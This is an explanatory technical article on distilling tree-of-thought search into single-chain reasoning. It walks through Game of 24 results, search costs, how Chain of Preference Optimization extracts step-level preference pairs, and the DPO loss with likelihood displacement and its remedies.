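# Distilling tree-of-thought search into chain-of-thought reasoning: methods and evidence

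## Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and the cost of search

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, the model writes out its intermediate steps in one sequence and then gives an answer. In tree-of-thought (ToT) reasoning, a search program repeatedly has the model propose several alternative next steps and score them, then continues from the best ones. Search often gives more accurate answers than a single chain, but it can require up to a hundred times as much generated text.

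Distillation is meant to give a model the accuracy of tree search without running the search for every question. A developer uses the slow tree search only to make training data, trains the model on the results, and then has it answer each question with a single chain. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, applied the idea to LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B models on question answering, fact verification and arithmetic, and reported accuracy comparable to that of the search. The significance of such a result depends a good deal on how much the search improves accuracy over a single chain.

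### One puzzle, one chain

Game of 24 is an arithmetic puzzle. The player receives four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used these four numbers to illustrate the search method they were introducing. A chain of thought for the puzzle runs to three lines:

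- 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)
- 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6)
- 4 × 6 = 24

Each line is a thought, and the question together with the thoughts written so far is a state. If x is the question and z₁, …, zₙ are the thoughts, the model draws each thought from p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) and then draws the answer y from p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ). In practice the model writes the thoughts and answer as one continuous passage, usually after a prompt with a few worked examples.

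In this procedure, the model never goes back to an earlier line. Suppose it opens with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24, so the attempt has failed after one line, although the model will normally still write the other two. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step.

Self-consistency is a low-compute way to compensate for unreliable chains. The model writes several chains independently, and a program returns the most common final answer. This works when correct chains agree, incorrect chains reach many different answers, and the answers are short enough to compare. It does not correct a chain partway through, and if most chains begin with a mistake they can't recover from, voting is unlikely to help.

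### Building a tree

Tree search over the same puzzle first requires deciding what counts as a thought. Yao and colleagues used one equation per thought in Game of 24, a word or two in crosswords and a short plan in a creative writing task. A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce several good and different candidates, yet large enough to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is usually too long to generate coherently.

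The program then generates candidates for the next thought. It can sample several independently, which works well for long thoughts because two sampled paragraphs will rarely be the same. For short thoughts, Yao and colleagues preferred to ask for a list in one call so that the model could avoid repeating itself. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a list might contain 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13. However, according to Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, models asked for a list tend to fall back on a few highly probable ideas, so the candidates can be less varied than independent samples.

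The state evaluator scores the candidate states. In the original method, it is the same language model under a different prompt. In Game of 24, the model judges whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It may try a quick calculation, such as (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 for 4, 4 and 10, or use common sense about size, as when the numbers are plainly too small. Yao and colleagues sampled three verdicts for each candidate. When a state was hard to grade on its own, such as a plan for a piece of writing, they had the model compare the alternatives and vote for one.

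These scores are guesses, whereas in classical search a programmer can often compute a lower bound on the distance to the goal, which guarantees something about the solution. Sharon surveyed a range of tree-of-thought systems and found none that computed its score from an explicit model of the problem, so none has such a guarantee. If a step is wrongly scored "impossible", the search can discard the only route to the answer.

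The last element is the order of exploration. Breadth-first search advances one level at a time. On the puzzle, the program scores all the first equations, keeps the best five, asks for second equations from each, and keeps the best five of the pooled results. It never returns to the candidates it drops. Depth-first search follows the most promising line until the evaluator judges it hopeless, then backs up to the previous state and tries another branch. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for Game of 24, which takes three steps, and depth-first search for crosswords, which take up to ten. Sharon sees the same division in later systems, which use breadth-first methods for shallow problems and depth-first search or Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for longer ones. MCTS estimates the value of a step from repeated simulated continuations.

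Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, treat all of these procedures as trees of different shapes. A chain is a single path, and self-consistency is several paths that meet only at the root. They also use a simple calculation to show why branching partway through can matter so much. In a problem of n steps, each step is right with probability ½, and a chain fails if any step is wrong. One chain succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and k independent chains succeed with probability at most k/2ⁿ. A program that recognises a bad step and retries from the last good state needs two attempts per step on average, or 2n in all. For ten steps, a single chain has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, while the search needs an average of 20 step attempts to finish.

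The advantage of tree search depends entirely on recognising bad steps. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that even small evaluator errors can eliminate this advantage if they are arranged in the worst possible way.

### Where search helped and where it hardly did

Yao and colleagues ran their tests in May 2023 with GPT-4, then the leading model. They used puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard, from a list of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them.

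| Method, GPT-4 in 2023 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no steps | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked by checking correctness | 49% |
| Tree of thought, keeping 1 state per step | 45% |
| Tree of thought, keeping 5 states per step | 74% |

The most informative comparison is with the best of 100 chains, where a checker with access to the correct answers picks the winner. The tree search had no such help. It also generated less text, about 5,500 tokens per puzzle against 6,700 for the 100 chains, so the amount of text can't explain its 74%. It seems to matter that the program used its tokens to explore alternatives to individual steps.

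The success rate also depended on the model. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved only 19% of the puzzles with the same kind of search. Yao and colleagues then split the work between the two models. They solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, but 31% with the roles swapped, so proposing a good equation was evidently harder than recognising one on this puzzle.

The gains were much smaller on more ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 went from 86% with a chain to 90% with a simple tree on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Yao and colleagues used 100 questions from each set, so these gains amount to four questions and one question, and a different sample could easily have erased either. They attribute the small gains to GPT-4 already being good at such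 tasks, and to StrategyQA mostly testing what a model knows.

Weaker models have more room to improve on GSM8K, but tree search may not be the best way to improve them. In *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model scored 77.6% with one chain and 83.0% with tree search, which used 10,800 tokens per question. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over 32 chains, scored 87.3% with 5,200 tokens.

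These results suggest that search is worth the extra computation when an early mistake can ruin an attempt, the model often makes that mistake, and an evaluator can detect it before the attempt ends. Game of 24 meets all three conditions. StrategyQA mostly doesn't, because a model that lacks a fact will probably lack it on every branch. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly find tree search most effective in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a checker or a test can reliably confirm a solution. Six of the seven datasets in Zhang and colleagues' distillation study are question answering or fact verification, which are closer to StrategyQA than to Game of 24, so search may have only a small advantage there for a trained chain to match.

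The 2023 figures are also out of date, although the gap on Game of 24 persisted for a while in models without special training in reasoning. In *MDToC* (2025), GPT-4o solved 9% of the puzzles with a chain and 88% with a tree. Models trained to reason at length before answering have changed this, though unevenly. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested three of them in June 2025 without coding tools and found that they still struggled with this kind of search. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, later gave the 100 puzzles Yao and colleagues had used to a dozen newer models, with a plain prompt and no search program. Scores ranged from 0 to 95.9%, and the best model beat the 2023 tree search.

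Search can still help a small model without that training. Potatmitis and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 Nano on six varied tasks, where it averaged 0.28 (out of 1) with a chain of thought and 0.41 with breadth-first tree search, at roughly 30 times the price. Better prompts and answer parsing raised the two scores to 0.40 and 0.51. Depth-first search scored only 0.09 with the original prompts, well below the chain, so adding search does not guarantee improvement.

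### Counting the calls

The expense of search follows from simple arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues generate 10 candidate thoughts from every state and keep the best 5 states at each step. Take a question that needs four steps. The first step starts from the question alone and yields 10 thoughts. Each later step starts from 5 states and yields 50. The tree therefore holds

10 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 160 thoughts,

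where a chain has 4. In general, with k candidates per state, b states kept and T steps, the count is k + (T − 1)bk, provided that k is at least b. Pruning is what keeps the number this low. If the program kept every state, four steps would produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 thoughts.

The model must also evaluate the thoughts it generates, and it scores each one several times to even out randomness in the scores. Yao and colleagues used three scorings per thought in Game of 24. At that rate, the 160 thoughts require 480 evaluations, for a total of 640 model calls, compared with one for the chain. Evaluations can also be long. For example, Zhang and colleagues have the model write a justification before it gives its verdict.

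Waiting time depends on both the number of calls and how many can run in parallel. A computer with enough memory can process the 50 thoughts of one level in parallel, but it can't start the next level until it has scored the current one. Zhang and colleagues found that tree search was about 57 times slower on average than a chain of thought on their own hardware.

In the Game of 24 experiments, a single chain generated about 67 tokens and a tree search 5,500, roughly 80 times as many. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the same search visits about 70 nodes with four model calls at each, or 280 calls per puzzle. The ratio depends heavily on the task and the settings, and Yao and colleagues report that tree search uses 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a chain.

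A better search can avoid some of this token use. Azarmehr and colleagues designed a procedure that chooses only between the newest state and the best one so far. It solved 81% of the Game of 24 puzzles using 15,300 tokens per puzzle, including prompts, while tree-of-thought solved 74% using 19,200. They report the better of two runs for their own method, which somewhat inflates its results. Saving a fifth of the tokens is worthwhile, but search still uses far more than a single chain.

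### Training a fast model on a slow search

The idea of searching during training, so that a model needn't search when it is used, is older than language-model reasoning. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning, with a tree search that used the network's output to look ahead. The search chose better moves than the network could choose alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves, which made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Thomas Anthony and colleagues published the same scheme that year for the board game Hex, calling it expert iteration because a fast network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a slow search (the expert). In Go, the rules settle who has won, which corrects mistaken evaluations, whereas a language model scoring its own reasoning may have no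 such check. AlphaGo Zero, however, still searched during its matches, because its network played much worse without the search.

Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 with no extra training. They closed their paper by proposing to fine-tune language models on deliberate choices, such as which of several possible paragraphs to write next.

The most direct way to do so is supervised fine-tuning. A developer gives an existing model example questions with the text it should write, and adjusts its weights to make that text more probable. In path imitation, the text is the sequence of thoughts that the search returned, as in TS-LLM, an earlier system that trained on the results of tree search. For the puzzle above, the model would learn to write the three correct equations but would learn nothing from 4 + 9 = 13, which the search generated and discarded.

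The dropped thought can be used in a preference pair, which consists of two continuations of the same state, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. Here, the preferred first move from 4, 9, 10 and 13 is 13 − 9 = 4, and the dispreferred one is 4 + 9 = 13. Training on such pairs, commonly with a loss called direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred thought relative to the other. Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, collects pairs from every step of the search.

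Zhang and colleagues asked whether chain-of-thought could gain the strategic depth of tree-of-thought and stay efficient. To be testable, the question has to be whether a trained model writing one chain can match the accuracy of search on specified tasks, with search run on a specified model. The tasks matter because GPT-4 in 2023 would have had to gain one point to match search on StrategyQA, but seventy on Game of 24. The search model matters because a trained chain that solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles would equal search on GPT-3.5 but fall far short of search on GPT-4. A developer can also run search on the newly trained model, which may again change the accuracy that the chain has to match.

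## Growing the search tree and extracting preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues build CPO's preference pairs from questions alone. The same model proposes the thoughts, scores them and later trains on the resulting pairs, so a developer needs neither human labels nor a separate reward model (a model trained to score text).

### Sampling one thought at a time

The prompt contains four worked examples followed by the new question. The examples set the format, in which "Step 1," opens the first thought, "Step 2," opens the second, and so on. In question answering, a thought is usually a smaller question and its answer. If the new question is about the nickname of the easternmost U.S. state, the first thought might be the question of which state that is, followed by the answer, Maine.

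At each state, the program independently samples 10 candidate thoughts from the same distribution that an ordinary chain uses. To keep the model from writing the rest of the chain, the program stops generation at the string "Step i+1,", which is "Step 2," when it samples first thoughts. The text before that string is the new thought, and adding it to the old state gives the new state.

The samples vary because the model sometimes chooses less probable words, and a higher temperature setting makes it do so more often. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.9 for SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and to 0.4 for their other six datasets. Because 0.4 is fairly low and the thoughts are only a sentence or two long, many of the 10 samples are likely to be similar or identical. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a community walkthrough,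 warns that independent sampling of short thoughts produces many duplicates.

Duplicate thoughts do more harm in training data than in a search at inference, where they mostly waste computation. If the search selects one copy of a thought, the other can become the dispreferred half of the same pair, which then provides no training signal. A close paraphrase is worse, because training will make a good thought less likely over a trivial difference in wording. Deleting exact duplicates before scoring takes little computation and seems worth doing, although it doesn't catch paraphrases.

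Developers who use a hosted model can also get duplicate samples by accident, because some services cache responses and return the stored text when a request is repeated. Hugging Face therefore tells readers to turn off caching before drawing several samples from one prompt.

### Scoring and pruning

The model next judges each new state. The evaluation prompt contains a general instruction, worked examples of judgements for the task, the question and all the thoughts so far. The instruction is to judge whether the thought "helps in partially or directly answering the original question". The model writes a justification and then gives a verdict of either "likely", which scores 10 points, or "impossible", which scores 1.

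A single verdict can depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the worked examples, so the program shuffles the examples, requests several verdicts on the same state and averages the points. An example command in the official code repository, sail-sg's *CPO*, requests five verdicts.

With five verdicts, a state's total can take only six values: 5, 14, 23, 32, 41 and 50. Dividing by five to get the average doesn't change the ranking. Among ten sibling thoughts, some must therefore tie, and the program has to break those ties, perhaps just by the order in which it lists the thoughts. How it breaks a tie between two possible last steps can determine which path the search selects, and so every label derived from that path.

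The program keeps the five best states at each step. It stops when the model writes "so the final answer is:" in a thought, and then returns the selected path.

### Turning the path into labels

The labelling begins only when the search has finished. Every thought on the selected path is preferred. For each one, the program goes back to its parent state, the one it continues, and collects the other thoughts that the model sampled there. These siblings are dispreferred. In symbols, if the selected path is z₁, …, z_T and C(sᵢ₋₁) is the set of thoughts sampled from state sᵢ₋₁, the dataset contains

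(sᵢ₋₁, zᵢ, z′) for every step i and every z′ in C(sᵢ₋₁) other than zᵢ.

Each entry is one preference pair. With k candidates per state and T steps, one selected path yields T(k − 1) pairs.

Sibling thoughts continue the same text, so they differ only in the latest step. Comparing thoughts from separate branches would mix the quality of the latest step with the quality of the different steps before it.

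A dispreferred thought may have survived the search's pruning. The program keeps five states at each level, and several of them may be siblings. If the selected path runs through one, its siblings become dispreferred even though they scored well enough to be kept. A dispreferred thought may also be true and useful but not part of the selected path.

The program never uses correct answers. Data is therefore easy to collect, since any question of the right kind will do, but a wrong path receives the same labels as a right one. On one dataset, search with the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, answered only about a third of the test questions correctly, so many preferred thoughts probably lead to wrong answers.

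Even a path with an acceptable answer can contain an error. Zhang and colleagues show one search path for a question about when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army. The first thought gives August 16, 1827, the second shortens this to 1827, and the path ends with 1827 as its answer. Edgar Allan Poe enlisted in May 1827, so the final answer is correct but the date in the first thought is wrong. The labelling rule would still mark all three thoughts as preferred.

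The labels also vary from run to run, because the thoughts and verdicts are sampled randomly. In *tree of thought llm*, the code for the original search method, Yao (2023) reports that a second run of the Game of 24 experiment solved 69% of the puzzles instead of 74%. Two searches of the same question can select different paths, so a thought preferred after one search may be dispreferred after the other.

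### A small tree worked by hand

The question about the easternmost state is one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. With a plain chain of thought, the model went off topic. It generated a question about a scientist at MIT, then one about who the scientist's father was, and answered "Vladimir Rus". Tree search found Maine and then its nickname, the Pine Tree State.

The tree below uses invented branches and scores to show how such a search could produce pairs. It is smaller than a real one, with three candidates per state and two states kept at each step, and the thoughts are shortened. Each score is the total of five verdicts, and the selected path is in bold.

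| Step | Previous thought | New thought | Invented score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | **The easternmost state is Maine** | 32 | Kept |
| 1 | None | The Atlantic states run from Maine to Florida | 41 | Kept |
| 1 | None | An MIT scientist won a prize in 2013 | 5 | Dropped |
| 2 | The easternmost state is Maine | **Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State** | 50 | Kept |
| 2 | The easternmost state is Maine | Maine's nickname is Vacationland | 32 | Dropped |
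| 2 | The easternmost state is Maine | Maine's capital is Augusta | 14 | Dropped |
| 2 | The Atlantic states run from Maine to Florida | The easternmost of these is Maine | 41 | Kept |
| 2 | The Atlantic states run from Maine to Florida | Florida's nickname is the Sunshine State | 23 | Dropped |
| 2 | The Atlantic states run from Maine to Florida | Georgia is on the Atlantic | 5 | Dropped |
| 3 | Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State | **So the final answer is: the Pine Tree State** | 50 | Search ends |
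| 3 | Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State | Maine's state tree is the white pine | 23 | Not used |
| 3 | Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State | So the final answer is: Maine | 14 | Not used |
| 3 | The easternmost of these is Maine | Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State | 50 | Not used |
| 3 | The easternmost of these is Maine | Maine borders Canada | 14 | Not used |
| 3 | The easternmost of these is Maine | Maine's capital is Augusta | 14 | Not used |

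The selected path has three thoughts, and each has two siblings, so the tree yields six pairs:

| Text so far | Preferred next thought | Dispreferred next thought |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The easternmost state is Maine | The Atlantic states run from Maine to Florida |
| The question | The easternmost state is Maine | An MIT scientist won a prize in 2013 |
| The question, then Maine | Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State | Maine's nickname is Vacationland |
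| The question, then Maine | Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State | Maine's capital is Augusta |
| The question, then Maine and its nickname | So the final answer is: the Pine Tree State | Maine's state tree is the white pine |
| The question, then Maine and its nickname | So the final answer is: the Pine Tree State | So the final answer is: Maine |

In the first pair, the dispreferred thought has the higher score, 41 against 32. Listing the Atlantic states looked promising and did lead to Maine, but it needed an extra step, and the other branch finished first. The third pair is harder to justify because it teaches the model to favour one true statement over another. Maine is also known as Vacationland, so the preference is reasonable only if the intended answer is the more common nickname.

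Six of the 15 thoughts appear in no pair because they come from the branch about the Atlantic states. One of them, "Maine's nickname is the Pine Tree State", is identical to the thought that the program marks as preferred elsewhere. The model learns nothing from this copy because no selected thought shares its parent node.

### Which siblings count as dispreferred

Taking every sibling is only one possible rule. When developers build preference data from whole answers, they often sample several answers, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar rule for single thoughts alongside two broader ones:

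- **Lowest score:** only the sibling with the lowest score is dispreferred.
- **Any lower score:** every sibling that scored below the selected thought is dispreferred.
- **All siblings:** every sibling is dispreferred, whatever its score.

They illustrate the rules with four siblings that score 5, 14, 23 and 32, where the search selected the path through the thought scoring 23. The lowest-score rule gives one pair, 23 over 5. The second rule adds 23 over 14. The third rule, which takes all siblings, also adds 23 over 32, which trains the model to prefer a thought that its own evaluator rated lower. On the small tree about Maine, the three rules would give three, five and six pairs.

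The reversal happens because, before the last step, the search uses a score only to decide whether to continue from a thought. A thought scoring 23 can pass that test and then lead to a better ending than a higher-scoring rival. The full path contains information that the evaluator lacked when it scored the early step, so it is reasonable to rank the thoughts by their paths instead of their early scores. However, the same model also scored the ending, so the later information is still the model's own evaluation.

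To compare the rules, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on data for Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require combining two facts. They used the same number of training pairs for each rule and found minimal differences in accuracy. The results were similar for LLaMA-2-13B on Bamboogle and for both models on Fever, a fact-verification dataset.

They conclude that the selected path is a better guide than intermediate scores to which thoughts should be preferred. The result supports the weaker claim that the scores don't carry much extra information, since the pairs that contradict them did not noticeably reduce performance. But the path-based labels did not perform noticeably better either. The tests used at most 300 questions per dataset, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two.

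The case for taking all siblings is mostly practical. The rules gave about equal accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues chose the one that extracts the most pairs from each question. At 10 candidates per state, it gives nine pairs per step, while the lowest-score rule gives one. The equal-sized comparison doesn't capture this advantage because it tests each rule with the same number of pairs. A developer with a thousand searched trees may need the extra pairs less than one with a hundred, and might reasonably choose a different rule.

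### How much data one question yields

Zhang and colleagues drew fewer than 300 training questions at random from each dataset, because search is slow and they saw no further gain from adding more. About 200 questions gave 6,531 preference pairs on average, or roughly 33 pairs per question.

This agrees with the labelling rule. Ten candidates leave nine siblings for each selected thought, so a three-step path yields 27 pairs and a four-step path yields 36. An average of 33 pairs corresponds to about 3.6 steps, which is plausible when many questions need two or three smaller questions and then a final-answer line.

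The dataset is less varied than its 6,531 pairs make it look, because all nine pairs at a given step share the same preferred thought. The pairs contain only about 726 preferred thoughts, which come from some 200 reasoning paths. If the search chose a bad path for one question, the mistake affects about 33 pairs.

The example command in sail-sg's repository does not use the settings in the paper. It samples 15 candidates from each state and keeps three states. For a question that takes four steps, the two sets of numbers compare as follows:

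| | Settings in the paper | Example command |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per state | 10 | 15 |
| States kept per step | 5 | 3 |
| Thoughts generated | 160 | 150 |
| Thoughts sampled along the selected path | 40 | 60 |
| Preference pairs | 36 | 56 |

The example command yields over 50% more pairs from a slightly smaller tree. Keeping fewer states means less of the search goes into branches that never produce a pair. But a narrower search is more likely to drop a good route early, which could make the selected paths worse.

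The reported total isn't enough to determine which settings produced the data. At 14 siblings per step, 33 pairs per question would mean an average of 2.3 steps, which is also possible for simple questions. Anyone reproducing the work should record the number of steps and siblings per step, and check the yield against T(k − 1). A much lower count may mean that the program is deleting duplicates or that searches are ending early. A much higher count may mean that it is labelling several paths per question.

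The search takes almost all the computation. A four-step question takes 960 model calls, one to generate each of its 160 thoughts and five to get verdicts on it. For 200 questions, that makes 192,000 calls, or about 29 for each pair. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 1,749 seconds per question for tree search with LLaMA-2-7B on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, searching 200 questions takes about four days. With Mistral-7B, which averaged 4,229 seconds, it takes nearly ten. The questions are independent, so a developer can finish sooner by dividing them among several processors.

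## Training on the pairs, one reasoning step at a time

CPO trains on its preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to fit models to judgements of whole answers. Zhang and colleagues kept the loss and changed only the text it compares, from whole answers to single reasoning steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore lists CPO among step-level methods, alongside others that compare tokens, sentences or turns of a conversation.

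### The loss for one pair

For a question x with a preferred answer w and a dispreferred answer l, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] )

- **π(w | x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to w after reading x. It is the product of the probabilities of w's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.
- **π_ref** is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training.
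- **β** is a positive number that sets how strongly a change relative to the reference model counts.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The expression inside σ is the margin, m. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began, and the loss falls when the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the dispreferred answer's.

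The formula comes from a longer procedure in which a developer trains a reward model on people's preferences, then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying far from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out the step that makes the reward model unnecessary. For any reward r, the best language model satisfies

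r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant that depends on the question but not on the answer y. Preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant drops out when both answers respond to the same question.

CPO replaces the question with a state s, and the two answers with sibling thoughts:

L_step = −log σ( β log [π(w | s) / π_ref(w | s)] − β log [π(l | s) / π_ref(l | s)] )

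The loss counts only the tokens of the two new thoughts, with the state as context. Both thoughts must continue the same state, because different states would have different constants, which wouldn't cancel. The full CPO objective is the average of this loss over all the pairs.

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest:

∇L_step = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(w | s) − ∇log π(l | s)]

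Each update pushes the log-probability of the preferred thought up and that of the dispreferred thought down with equal weight. That weight, βσ(−m), shrinks as the margin m grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence.

Path imitation uses a simpler loss, −log π(w | s), summed over the steps of the selected path, with no term for rejected thoughts. Training on it can make a rejected sibling more likely, even though the combined probability of all the alternatives to the selected thought falls. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* when they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model on correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Incorrect solutions also became more likely and stayed nearly as likely as the correct ones. This is plausible because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much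 of their wording.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −12 to the preferred thought and −10 to its sibling. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred thought gains | −11 | −13 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Both thoughts lose | −14 | −18 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

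Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whichever thought is more probable under the model. In this example, the wrong thought is initially about seven times as probable as the right one.

In the second row, the preferred thought has gained 1 and its sibling has lost 3. The margin is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513. Their order has also reversed, with the preferred thought now about seven times as likely as its sibling.

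A smaller drop in the loss can leave the model still favouring the wrong thought. For example, log-probabilities of −11.5 for the right thought and −10.5 for the wrong one give a loss of 0.644. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a single chain will take a different step.

The third row is more worrying. The preferred thought's log-probability has fallen by 2 and its sibling's by 8, which gives a margin of 0.1 × (−2 + 8) = 0.6 and the lowest loss in the table. Yet the preferred thought is now only 14% as likely as before training. The lost probability has gone to thoughts outside the pair, whose quality the loss doesn't measure.

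### When the preferred thought becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

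They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained LLaMA-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

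This can happen because a language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so an update that makes one thought less likely can also make a similar one less likely. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO update raises a response's likelihood if the response truly wins comparisons more often than the current model implies. By this rule alone, a thought selected by CPO should become more likely, since it wins all nine of its comparisons.

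Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's internal vectors. A model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by comparing that vector with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Because the words are similar, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what represents "No", and the remainder may raise the score of an unrelated or opposite word.

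For longer responses, they measure similarity with a score they call CHES. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two responses, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

where a higher score means more similar responses. They grouped pairs from a general instruction dataset by this score and trained three models on each group. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost. Arka Pal and colleagues had earlier blamed pairs that differ by only a few edits, but edit distance did not predict the losses in these tests. It may still matter in reasoning data. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes pairs of similar solutions, one shorter than the other, on which DPO lowered both probabilities and reduced accuracy.

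CPO's pairs seem exposed to this problem, since siblings continue the same text and often differ by a few words. In one pair from the small tree about Maine, "the Pine Tree State" is preferred to "Vacationland". Length may add to the risk, because Razin and colleagues found that in high-scoring pairs the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. This could easily happen at CPO's last step, where the preferred thought is a brief final answer and some of its siblings contain another question.

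How much harm this does depends on where the probability goes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO reducing performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and displaced probability can easily land on a wrong one. A thought about Maine can be reworded in many harmless ways, but changing one digit in a correct sum makes it wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report the probabilities of their preferred thoughts before and after training. Accuracy generally rose, so any displacement was probably mostly harmless, but it could still have limited the gains.

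Pipano and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect the effect. DPO is derived from a longer procedure that penalises the model for departing from its reference on any possible response. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under the weaker penalty, the best solution cuts the probability of every response in the dataset, preferred or not, to at most 1/e (37%) of its original value, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet when the dataset has only a handful of thoughts per state. The proof applies to ideal solutions, and a short training run with small updates may stop well before reaching one.

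### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy is to add the path-imitation loss back in. Pang and colleagues use

L_total = L_DPO − α log π(w | x) / |w|

where |w| is the number of tokens in the preferred response and α sets the weight of the new term. They tried values from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. The same formula works for CPO if the state replaces the question.

Suppose that the preferred thought in the worked example has 20 tokens. With α = 1, the losses become:

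| | DPO loss | Likelihood term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0.600 | 1.293 |
| Preferred thought gains | 0.513 | 0.550 | 1.063 |
| Both thoughts lose | 0.437 | 0.700 | 1.137 |

The result in which the preferred thought gains probability now has the lowest loss. The displaced result still has a lower total loss than the starting point, so the term discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. A larger α discourages it more but brings training closer to plain path imitation.

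Pang and colleagues tested the likelihood term on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions. Plain DPO made the correct solutions less likely during training and reached 61.8% accuracy. With the term, the correct solutions became more likely and accuracy reached 73.1%. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions before plain DPO did not help, with accuracy at 60.3%. *ChainPrune* also reports that the term maintained or improved accuracy on math problems. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little decline in the likelihood of preferred responses with a similar term, but did not run the same training without it, so the term's contribution there is unknown.

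Another remedy, DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024), adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less probable than under the reference model. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a likelihood term only to preferred tokens that the model predicts with low confidence. Pipano and colleagues change the penalty underlying DPO so that β effectively rises as a response loses probability, which counteracts a further fall.

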